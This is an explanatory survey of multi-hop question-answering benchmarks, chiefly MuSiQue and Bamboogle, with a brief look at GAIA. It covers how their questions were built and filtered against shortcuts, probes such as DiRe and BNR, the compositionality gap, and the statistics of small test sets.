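Every question is about named entities and the relations between them, so *HyperProve* (2026) calls the benchmark "entity-centric". The benchmark favours retrievers that turn text into a graph of entities and relations, since the questions came from such a graph.

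Two studies of recent models disagree about which question types are easy. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.98 for recovering the links between steps on comparison questions, 0.63 on two-step chains and 0.31 on bridge-comparison questions. Models also reversed links on family questions. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that models got every hop right on 94% to 100% of bridge-comparison questions, but on only 50% to 68% of comparison questions. Some of its comparison questions came from HotpotQA, and it counted irrelevant extra steps as errors, which were common on comparison questions. A model can therefore find all four facts about two films and their directors and still fail to lay out the links as the dataset does. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* attributes the high bridge-comparison scores to models recognizing surface patterns, which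 is plausible for questions that come from 62 templates.

### Do the questions still need several hops?

Ho and colleagues' main argument that the template questions require multi-hop reasoning is that a single-hop model scored 55.9 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA. The 55.9 is almost certainly for filtered questions, because a model of the same kind averaged 86.7 on the whole dataset. This makes the gap less impressive, because the filter selected questions that this kind of model fails, while HotpotQA's filter used a different model. Guessing, however, narrows the gap, because 2WikiMultihopQA has about twice HotpotQA's share of comparison questions, on which a single-hop model can get more points by luck. Either way, 55.9 is a high score on questions chosen because a similar model had failed them.

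Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that shortcuts based on shared words, like the one in HotpotQA's question about the Oberoi family's hotel company, are common in a small HotpotQA sample but not in 2WikiMultihopQA. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared one search with two. They pooled the paragraphs from each benchmark's development questions and counted how often a system found every supporting paragraph. On HotpotQA, a single search that returned ten paragraphs succeeded on 50.5% of questions, and their two-round method, with about the same number of paragraphs, succeeded on 53.8%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, excluding plain comparison questions, the figures were 16.9% and 47.3%.

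For three quarters of the development set, a system that has to find its own paragraphs gains a lot from a search that builds on an earlier one. The program's checks help explain why. The paragraph with the answer must not mention the name in the question, so a search for that name tends to miss it. But the starting paragraph must name the bridge entity, and the next paragraph is the summary of that entity's article. Once a system has read the starting paragraph, it can usually find the next one by searching for that entity's name.

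## How does MuSiQue make each step necessary?

The program used to build 2WikiMultihopQA checked that no single paragraph linked the name in a question to its answer, yet a model that never combines paragraphs still solved four fifths of the questions. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from a large pool of existing single-hop questions. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in a second question, and kept a pair only if trained models failed the second question when that answer was hidden.

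### Why longer questions can favor shortcuts

A short calculation explains why they tested every join. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, and the hops succeed or fail independently. It then completes all $k$ hops with probability at most $p^k$. A model that ignores everything except the last hop succeeds with some probability $r$, which stays the same however many hops come before. With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$:

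| Hops | All steps ($p^k$) | Last step only ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The shortcut is less likely than the full route to give the right answer at two hops, but more likely at four. Adding hops therefore doesn't make a better test by itself, because it lowers the success rate of a model that does every step without lowering that of a model that skips steps. A four-hop question favors the full route only if $r$ is below 0.66. A dataset's designer has little control over $p$, which depends on the model, so Trivedi and colleagues set out to lower $r$. They call a question connected if each step needs the answers to the steps it builds on.

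### From single-hop questions to chains

The single-hop questions came from five datasets based on English Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each question has a paragraph that contains its answer. Errors add up when questions are joined, so if 5% of single-hop questions were faulty, about 19% of four-hop chains would contain a fault. Trivedi and colleagues therefore discarded every question that none of five large models could get even partly right, assuming it was probably faulty. This also limits how hard a hop can be, since at least one model from 2021 or earlier got each remaining question at least partly right.

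Two questions can form a pair if the answer to one is a named entity, called the bridge entity, that appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" can be paired with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" because Sam Nujoma is the answer to the first. To avoid joining two people who share a name, MuSiQue kept a pair only if three programs all identified both mentions as the same entity. Crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs they checked.

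The next step, the disconnection filter, removes most of the shortcuts. The software masks the bridge entity, so the second question becomes "Who succeeded ___?" Two copies of Longformer, a 2020 model that can read long inputs, try to answer it from the supporting paragraph and nine similar ones. If only one of those ten paragraphs mentions a successor, the models can answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" without knowing whom he succeeded, so the filter drops the pair. Trivedi and colleagues kept a masked question if the models' average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models sometimes failed to identify the right paragraph.

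Only 26.5% of the masked questions passed, so when questions are joined just because they share an entity, models can answer nearly three quarters of the second steps without the first. A separate filter removed first questions that the models could answer without any paragraphs, either from memory or from the wording, and 74.5% of first questions passed.

Written as a formula, let $M$ be the model, $C$ the supplied paragraphs, $a_i$ the answer to step $q_i$, and $q_i^{m_j}$ the same step with the answer to step $q_j$ masked. A question meets the MuSiQue condition if

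$$M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \ \text{ for every } q_i \text{ that depends on } q_j, \qquad M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i \ \text{ for every } q_i.$$

In practice, Trivedi and colleagues checked the no-paragraph half only for the first question of each pair.

Pairs that passed can be linked into longer questions, because the second question of one pair can be the first of another. MuSiQue has six shapes:

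| Hops | How the steps connect | What the question asks | Answers along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chain | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia | Sam Nujoma → Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| 3 | Chain | The currency used where Billy Giles died | Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling |
| 3 | Two separate steps lead to the last | When the company that "McDonaldization" refers to opened its first branch in Horndean's country | McDonald's and England → 1974 |
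| 4 | Chain | When Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of a woman known for bringing in Louis XVI style died | Marie Antoinette → Maria Theresa → Vienna → 1805 |
| 4 | Two separate steps lead to a third, then a fourth | How many Germans live in a former colony, identified by Aruba's continent and Prazeres's country | South America and Portugal → Brazil → 5 million |
| 4 | A two-step chain and a separate step lead to the last | When the captors of Malakoff reached the region around Philipsburg | Saint Martin → Caribbean, and French → 1625 |

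The dataset has 16,899 two-hop, 5,910 three-hop and 2,005 four-hop questions. Four-hop questions make up 8% of the whole dataset but 17% of the development set, where about half the questions are two-hop.

### Splits, distractors and human rewriting

Many MuSiQue questions share parts, and the dataset has only 4,132 different final answers, about one for every six questions. Under an ordinary random split, the same single-hop question could appear in both the training and test sets. Trivedi and colleagues therefore split the data so that no training question shares a single-hop question, an answer to any hop or a supporting paragraph with a development or test question.

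The distractors are paragraphs that support other single-hop questions. The software finds them by searching with the single-hop questions after removing the bridge entities, so they match the remaining wording.

Seventeen crowd workers, chosen from 100 who took a trial, then combined each set of linked questions into one. They read the single-hop questions and paragraphs, checked that the bridge mentions referred to the same entity, and wrote a question that used every step. Trivedi and colleagues asked for short questions but allowed two sentences. The work cost about $11,000.

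To measure what each precaution adds, they built versions of the dataset without it and trained models on them. The numbers are answer F1 on the development questions:

| Version | Model reads all paragraphs | Model reads one paragraph | Model never sees the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 42.3 | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| Without the disconnection filter | 60.6 | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| With a random split | 87.3 | 85.1 | 69.5 |
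| With distractors from all of Wikipedia | 50.3 | 41.7 | 12.4 |

The split matters most. With a random split, a model that never sees the question scores 69.5, presumably by recognizing paragraphs and answers from training. The comparisons for the filter and the split are slightly confounded, because a model rather than people worded the questions in those versions. Taking distractors from the pool also stops models from spotting the supporting paragraphs by their style. A model without the question identified them with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, and 0.0 when they came from the pool.

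The extra length adds less protection against shortcuts. When the number of paragraphs from the pool doubled from ten to 20, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 28.0 to 32.0, while the score of the model that reads everything fell from 54.1 to 42.3. So the longer context mainly makes reading harder.

MuSiQue-Full, the second version, pairs each question with an unanswerable twin. The software makes the twin by picking one hop of the question and making sure its answer appears in none of the 20 paragraphs. The model has to say whether each question is answerable, and it gets zero for the pair if it is wrong about either twin. The best test-set F1 fell from 52.3 to 34.8 on this version, and the one-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A model that looks for an answer of the right type will usually find one in both twins, so it can't tell them apart. One of the researchers checked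 50 of these items and agreed with the label on 45.

### Measuring shortcuts with DiRe

The one-paragraph models of 2019 showed that shortcuts exist, but not how much of an ordinary model's score comes from them. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues designed a probe to measure this, called DiRe, short for "disconnected reasoning". A model's reasoning is disconnected if it can find the answer from separate parts of the evidence without using one part to interpret another.

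Their example asks for a country that became independent in the year the Cold War started. The intended route is to find the year, 1947, and then the country, India. If only one paragraph mentions a country gaining independence, a model can pick India without looking up the year. The probe works as follows:

1. Remove the Cold War paragraph, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
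2. Put that paragraph back, remove the one about India, and ask again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and score it as usual.

If the answer is right, the model has reached it without ever having both facts in front of it. For questions with more supporting paragraphs, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups, which gives three divisions for three paragraphs and seven for four. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the two groups, and let $\hat a(S_1, S_2)$ be the more confident of the answers given without $S_1$ and without $S_2$. The score for a question with reference answer $a$ is the best over all divisions:

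$$\mathrm{DiRe} = \max_{\{S_1, S_2\}} F_1\big(\hat a(S_1, S_2),\, a\big).$$

To estimate how well a model can score on a whole dataset by using shortcuts, researchers train a strong model on these reduced contexts and average its scores. They can also run the probe on a normally trained model to see how much of its score remains. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe on a model that can only read one paragraph at a time. Its score barely changed, as expected if the probe measures what a model can do without combining paragraphs.

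The DiRe probe can misclassify reasoning that relies on remembered facts, which matters more now than in 2020. If a model remembers from training that the Cold War began in 1947 and uses the year to choose India, it has connected two facts, but DiRe counts this as a shortcut because one of them wasn't in the text.

### HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue compared

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA have far more training questions than MuSiQue, which would make them look easier. Trivedi and colleagues therefore trained on about 20,000 questions from each. They also had the same seven crowd workers answer 125 questions from each dataset, mixed together. All scores are answer F1:

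| Who or what answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, most common of three answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| People, best of three answers | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
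| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On MuSiQue the best model scores 28 points below people, compared with 10 on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. A model that never sees the question still scores 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and finds the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0, so the distractors in that dataset are easy to tell apart from the real evidence.

MuSiQue's low DiRe score partly reflects low scores on the benchmark overall, so it is weaker evidence that the questions prevent shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues' model, which selects paragraphs before answering, scores 47.3 on MuSiQue with all the evidence and 37.8 under DiRe, so disconnected reasoning recovers 80% of its score. The share is also 80% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and it is 92% on HotpotQA. By this measure, the 2021 models combined facts on MuSiQue about as rarely as on 2WikiMultihopQA. However, people score 40 points above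 the DiRe score on MuSiQue, compared with 16 on HotpotQA and 20 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so a model that learns to connect facts can gain much more on MuSiQue.

The F1 scores by number of hops fit the calculation with $p$ and $r$. The best model, which splits a question into steps and answers them one after another, scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A success rate of 0.76 per hop would give 58, 44 and 33. A model that answers in one go scored about 42 whatever the number of hops, as a shortcut would. The match is only rough, since F1 is not a probability.

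### Are the questions good enough?

Chaining three or four facts can produce questions that nobody would ask. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions and removed seven as faulty. They concluded that one four-hop question can't be understood as a single question. It asks how a people, identified through new coins of the Ajuran Empire, were expelled from "the natural boundary between Thailand and Vat Yotkeo's country". Another asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, but Mahmoud Mirza is such a child, and all nine models tested gave his name. A third asks which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. Tao and colleagues looked only at questions that at most two of the nine models had answered correctly, so the true share of faulty questions may be above 9%.

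Other researchers have found similar problems. *DeCoRe* (2024), a paper on reducing made-up answers, lists MuSiQue questions that ask for the genre of a record label, although a label usually releases music in several genres. In *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023), Su, Le and colleagues read 50 answers that the official scoring had marked wrong and judged 22% of them correct but worded differently.

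These faults probably explain part of the lower human score of 78.0. The workers identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 93.9, so they usually found the evidence and lost points on the answer. When only the best of three answers counts, people score almost the same on MuSiQue (88.6) as on 2WikiMultihopQA (89.0). A model with an F1 in the high 70s on MuSiQue therefore scores about as well as one careful person, and much of the points it still loses come from wording.

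A more serious problem is the filter's age. Questions passed because models from 2020 and 2021 failed their masked versions, but stronger models may succeed. Trivedi and colleagues found some evidence of this when they repeated the filtering on the development questions with models trained on the finished dataset. Only 79.0% of the masked second steps passed. If the failures were spread evenly, only about half of the four-hop chains would have all three joins intact ($0.79^3 = 0.49$). They also found that the questions weren't hard only for models like those used in the filter, since the HotpotQA baseline, an older type of model, scored just 13.6 on MuSiQue.

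Large language models also have knowledge that the 2021 models lacked. In the Billy Giles question, a reader who gets as far as Belfast already knows that the city is in Northern Ireland and what currency is used there, so neither step requires a lookup.

### Do current models need every hop?

Tao and colleagues tested this by deleting evidence. They gave three 2026 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, each question with all its paragraphs. Then they removed the evidence for one hop at a time and asked again. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), is the share of deletions that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Let $I$ be the set of questions a model answers correctly with all the evidence, $H_i$ the hops of question $i$, and $D_{ih} = 1$ if the model still answers correctly without the evidence for hop $h$:

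$$\mathrm{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih}).$$

If every hop were necessary, BNR would be 100%. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of unneeded text. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. A language-model judge scored the answers, so these numbers are not comparable with the F1 scores above.

| Benchmark | Questions | Correct with all evidence | Correct with one hop's evidence deleted | Correct with other text deleted | BNR |
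|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |

MuSiQue does better than the other two, but correct answers still stay correct after almost three quarters of the deletions. Part of its lead may come from the method, since Tao and colleagues deleted whole paragraphs from MuSiQue but only the supporting sentences from the others. MuSiQue is also no longer the hardest of the three when the paragraphs are supplied. However, its 790 questions are only those that Tao and colleagues could rebuild, which may have favored clean questions.

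Some of the surviving answers must come from memory or from other paragraphs that happen to mention the answer. On these 790 questions, deletions of the final hop, which usually holds the answer, make up about 41% of the average. Even if every answer survived the other deletions, about a third would have to survive the final-hop deletions to reach the observed rate.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 questions. They replaced the people, places and works with invented names so that a model can't answer from memory, and split some facts into two statements that a reader has to combine. They also added complete alternative paths that lead to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which Harbor Museum displays, and his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A model that only looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two, and has to check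 who wrote each one.

BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. The gap between the best and worst of the three models grew from 2.6 points to 15.0. When the models were wrong, 64% to 70% of their answers exactly matched the one at the end of a competing path. Two annotators checked 100 rebuilt questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98.

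To see which changes mattered, Tao and colleagues added them separately to the 73 sound questions in their sample of 80. A "strict" competing path departs from the right one only at the hop it is meant to protect, and a "flexible" one may depart later. The older models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1:

| Version | Accuracy, three 2026 models | Accuracy, six older models | BNR, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
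| Original MuSiQue | 94.9 | 65.5 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten facts | 93.0 | 58.8 | 57.9 |
| Plus flexible competing paths | 89.8 | 34.2 | 85.2 |
| Plus strict competing paths | 87.9 | 25.3 | 86.8 |
| Plus both | 82.8 | 19.5 | 91.3 |

About half of the rise in BNR came before any competing paths were added, but the 57.9% is mostly what one would expect from deleting the final hop. An invented answer should appear only in that hop, so those deletions alone would give a BNR of about 41%. On that assumption, models still answered correctly after roughly seven in ten deletions of an earlier hop. Invented names stop a model from recalling the answer, but competing facts are needed to stop it from skipping to the last step. The original distractors may prevent this skipping better than the version without competing paths, where the invented facts could stand out.

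BNR measures whether an answer depends on the evidence, not how the model reached it. The rebuilt questions also test a narrow skill, since few people need to read about invented people in passages originally written about real people.

### Where the written reasoning goes wrong

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) examined the reasoning that six models wrote out when answering 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate R1. After removing questions whose paragraphs lacked the answer, the annotators had 1,080 answers to analyze.

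The annotators counted each new document a model drew on as a hop, compared the hops with the intended ones, and put each answer into one of seven categories. These include the right number of hops with all of them correct, too few hops, irrelevant hops before the intended ones were complete, and a misread question. The annotators separately marked "overthinking", which covers needless detail and checking the same fact more than twice.

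On 2WikiMultihopQA, most models followed the intended hops exactly in about 80% of answers. On MuSiQue, the larger models followed them exactly in 45% to 65%. Overthinking was most common on MuSiQue, at 37% to 62% of answers depending on the model, compared with 19% to 41% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 12% to 41% on HotpotQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overthinking rate on MuSiQue. The most common failure overall was using more documents than necessary.

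Some of these extra hops may not be errors. MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs, many chosen to look relevant, and a careful reader would examine several before settling on one. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the right answer on MuSiQue without following the intended path. This fits Tao and colleagues' deletion results, in which models often didn't need the intended evidence.

The results by number of hops come from few questions. The smallest Llama-based model followed the intended path on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop and 9% of four-hop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on questions with up to three hops, but 45% of its four-hop answers contained early irrelevant steps. These percentages are consistent with 30 two-hop, 19 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, which would make Claude's 45% five answers out of 11. A larger study would need to automate the annotation, which took about four minutes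 per MuSiQue answer. When GPT-4.1 mini annotated the answers, it agreed with the human annotators on 74% to 93% of them for 2WikiMultihopQA, but on only 47% to 78% for MuSiQue.

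## What can Bamboogle's 125 questions show?

MuSiQue used trained models to remove questions with shortcuts. For Bamboogle, published in 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues wrote two-hop questions by hand and kept those that a search engine got wrong when they typed in the whole question. Bamboogle therefore tests whether a system can find what one direct search misses. But with only 125 questions, it often can't show which of two systems is better.

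### Writing the questions

*ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to run several searches at once, describes how Bamboogle's questions were written. The question writers opened a random Wikipedia article and combined two facts from it into one question. For example, one question asks which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus. Answering it requires knowing that the spacecraft was Voyager 2, the bridge entity, and that Voyager 2 launched on a Titan IIIE. The writers kept a question if the answer at the top of the search results was wrong.

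According to *Erase to Improve* (2025), a single Google query fails on such questions because the facts are spread over several sources. That can't be the whole explanation, since both Voyager facts come from one article. The Voyager question is more likely hard because it doesn't name the spacecraft.

Guessing gains almost nothing on Bamboogle, unlike on 2WikiMultihopQA. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, split each question into its two facts by hand. Both facts are supposed to be on Wikipedia, but they could find them for only 112 of the 125 questions. Of the answers to those 112 questions, 108 are names, dates or numbers, and only one is yes or no.

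They also tested two models with none, one or both of the facts. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100:

| What the model gets | LLaMA 2 13B | Flan-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 6 | 22 |
| Question and first fact | 28 | 37 |
| Question and second fact | 10 | 95 |
| Question and both facts | 56 | 94 |

Flan-T5, a Google model trained on many question-answering tasks, did as well with only the second fact, which contains the answer, as with both. There were no distractors, so it could copy the only date or name of the right type. So Bamboogle's second hop is easy for some models once they have the right text, and finding that text is harder.

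### The compositionality gap

The same 2022 work introduced the compositionality gap, which measures how often a model knows both facts but can't combine them. A model might know that Voyager 2 was the first spacecraft to approach Uranus, and which rocket launched Voyager 2, and still get the combined question wrong. To measure the gap, researchers ask the two parts separately and then the whole question:

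$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both parts right and the whole wrong}}{\text{questions with both parts right}}.$$

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the compositionality gap on four simple tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

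Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark that mixes common sense and arithmetic, subtracts the share of combined questions its models got right (51% on average) from the share where they got both steps right (80%), and reports a gap of 29 points. In about three quarters of the wrong combined answers, the model had both steps right. Those cases make up about 37% of all questions, and dividing by 80% gives a gap of about 46% under the first definition. Subtraction gives a smaller number because models also answer some combined questions correctly after missing a step.

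The gap between answering sub-questions and answering the combined question can remain even when the model doesn't have to recall any facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) put the facts, which were about invented people and places, in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. When the model answered every sub-question correctly, it still failed the combined question 88.9% of the time.

A Bamboogle score does not measure the compositionality gap, because the dataset has no sub-questions. If a model misses the rocket question, it may not know which spacecraft came first, or it may know both facts and fail to connect them. A correct answer doesn't show that the model connected the facts, either. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside Llama 3 3B as it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. The model seemed to go straight from film to year.

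### What the search-engine filter tests

The filter guarantees that one search engine, at one time, gave a wrong answer to each question as written. It does not test whether a model already knows the answer. Park, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Elicitation for Guiding Multi-Step Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later added Llama 3 models to their experiments. These are their exact-match scores when the model had no documents, and when it had the results of one search with the original question:

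| Model | Bamboogle, no search | Bamboogle, one search | MuSiQue, no search | MuSiQue, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.4 | 52.8 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.6 | 57.0 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.8 | 67.2 | 21.4 | 25.2 |

Llama 3 70B answered almost two thirds of the questions correctly from memory. The best method in the paper, which searches separately for each part of the question, reached 72.0%, so searching added only about seven points, or nine questions. For a model that can answer this many questions from memory, the score mostly measures what it already knows.

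One search added little for the two stronger models, as one would expect if the filter still worked. But it added 7.4 points for Llama 3 8B, so a single search helps with some of the questions.

Search engines have changed as well, and many now put an answer written by a language model above the links. Because the set is fixed, a question that a single search now answers correctly still counts as hard. Many recent papers don't use a web search engine, and the filter doesn't ensure that the questions are hard for a retriever that searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

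### How large is the sampling error?

Each Bamboogle question is worth 0.8 points. Suppose a system answers 54 of the 125 correctly, which is 43.2%. If the same writers had produced another 125 questions in the same way, the system would probably have scored somewhat higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

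$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = p \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}.$$

The standard error for a score of 43.2% is $\sqrt{0.432 \times 0.568 / 125} = 0.044$, so the 95% confidence interval extends 8.7 points either side, from 34.5% to 51.9%. A competing system with 46 correct answers scores 36.8%, which is inside that interval.

To compare the two scores properly, one needs the error of their difference. If the systems answered separate sets of 125 questions, this would be

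$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{0.0443^2 + 0.0431^2} = 0.062.$$

The lead on Bamboogle's 125 questions is 6.4 points, with a margin of error of 12.1 points, so the rival could be the better system. If the scores were the same on HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions, the margin of error would be 1.6 points.

These intervals cover only the chance variation in which questions are in the set. They don't account for wrong reference answers, and Bamboogle's questions are not a random sample from any well-defined pool, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

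### Comparing systems question by question

Usually both systems answer the same 125 questions, which allows a stronger test. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the first system gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's formula for paired scores becomes

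$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The more the systems agree on which questions are hard, the smaller the paired error. It is usually smaller than the unpaired error, even for unrelated models.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If neither system were better, each question they disagree on would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability, called the p-value, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this is below 0.05. The table applies both methods to the lead of eight questions, 54 against 46:

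| Questions where the systems disagree | Split | Lead in points, with 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 6.4 ± 5.3 | 0.04 |
| 28 | 18 to 10 | 6.4 ± 8.2 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 34 to 26 | 6.4 ± 12.1 | 0.37 |

If two systems' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 60 questions, which gives the same margin as the unpaired calculation. The lead is significant only if the systems disagree on about a dozen. A reader can't tell which row applies from the two scores alone, so papers would have to publish the result for each question.

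Small gaps are hard to confirm even on large benchmarks. In *evalci*, a software library for these tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Per-question results weren't public, so Chandrahas had to use the weaker unpaired test, and a paired test might have confirmed more gaps. Papers that compare many methods on Bamboogle need a similar correction, because with enough comparisons some differences will look significant by chance.

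Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a benchmark will detect 80% of the time. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, that difference is about 17 points for 125 questions if each model answers each question once. Answering each question ten times lowers it to about 10 points by averaging out variation between runs, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 125 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

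### How papers use the set

Bamboogle has no training questions, so papers use it to test whether a method works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Jin and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and tested on seven datasets, including Bamboogle. Su and colleagues, who only prompted their models, had to take worked examples from MuSiQue. Bamboogle is useful as an out-of-domain test, although its questions have been public since 2022.

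The search tool varies more. Su and colleagues used Google's search service over the whole web, and Park and colleagues also used Google. Zhao and colleagues gave their model three passages per search from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *OptiSet* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which passages a model should read, started with 20 passages retrieved from a collection of 21 million.

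*Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Bamboogle as part of a test of programs that reorder search results. It starts with all 125 Bamboogle questions and 2,000 from each of the three larger benchmarks, then drops those for which a word-matching search found too little relevant text, leaving 2,061 of the 6,125 questions. This filter probably removes many of the Bamboogle questions, since Bamboogle's makers chose questions that a direct search fails on.

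Bamboogle has no official scoring program either. Su and colleagues used MuSiQue's, while *OptiSet* counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. The number of runs also differs. Park and colleagues averaged four runs on Bamboogle but did only one on the other benchmarks. Bamboogle scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Without any search, the model in *OptiSet* got 13.6% of the questions right, while Llama 3 8B scored 45.4 in Park and colleagues' tests, where it saw six examples and wrote out its reasoning first.

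### A small set in a large average

Papers often average their results across datasets, giving each dataset equal weight regardless of size. One extra right answer on Bamboogle then raises the average by the same amount as 59 extra right answers on HotpotQA's full development set.

*OptiSet* shows the effect clearly. Its main comparison between training methods averages three datasets, and the new method scores 27.78, compared with 25.76 for a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The table breaks down the two-point gain. The paper's average combines exact match with F1, so the last column does too:

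| Dataset | Questions | Right with DPO | Right with the new method | Share of the gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 500 | 187 | 194 | 24% |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 26 | 32 | 72% |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 258 | 262 | 4% |

Six extra right answers on Bamboogle add three times as much to the average gain as seven on HotpotQA. If every question counted equally, the new method would lead by 17 right answers out of 3,042, or about 0.6 points. By McNemar's test, its six-answer lead on Bamboogle is significant only if DPO correctly answered none of the questions the new method missed. If the new method alone answered seven questions correctly and DPO alone answered one, the p-value is 0.07.

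Bamboogle has less weight in an average over seven datasets, but it still matters. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. With the base version, their method beat Search-R1 by 2.4 points on average, and Bamboogle accounted for about 38% of that lead. With the instruction-tuned version, the lead was 5.5 points, and Bamboogle accounted for about 10%. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, Bamboogle's sampling error alone would add a margin of error of about 1.75 points to the seven-dataset average, which is most of the smaller lead but less than a third of the larger one.

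## What does GAIA test that the Wikipedia benchmarks do not?

Most GAIA answers don't appear in any page or file, so an assistant has to work them out, whereas a model can often copy the answer to a Bamboogle question from the right Wikipedia text. One GAIA question comes with an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks. The assistant has to open the file, identify the drink columns, add up the rest and write $89706.00.

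Mialon and colleagues meant GAIA's 466 questions to be easy for people, if tedious, and hard for machines. Each question calls for exact actions, usually several in a row, and has one short answer that a program can check. The design was inspired by proof of work, a computing puzzle that takes a lot of effort to solve but only a moment to check. Other benchmark makers in 2023 were moving toward exam questions in fields like law, where models were already overtaking people.

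GAIA is only partly a test of search. The GAIA paper sorts the tools that annotators used into five groups: web browsing, handling images, audio and video, coding (anything from a calculator to Python), reading files such as PDFs and spreadsheets, and things a language model can do unaided. Some questions are puzzles with nothing to look up. One describes a Rubik's cube in pieces and asks for the two colors on the missing piece. GPT-4 answered red and yellow, but the correct answer is green and white.

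GAIA requires agents to browse and read websites, but never to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, because its creators didn't want to spam real sites. All the questions are in English.

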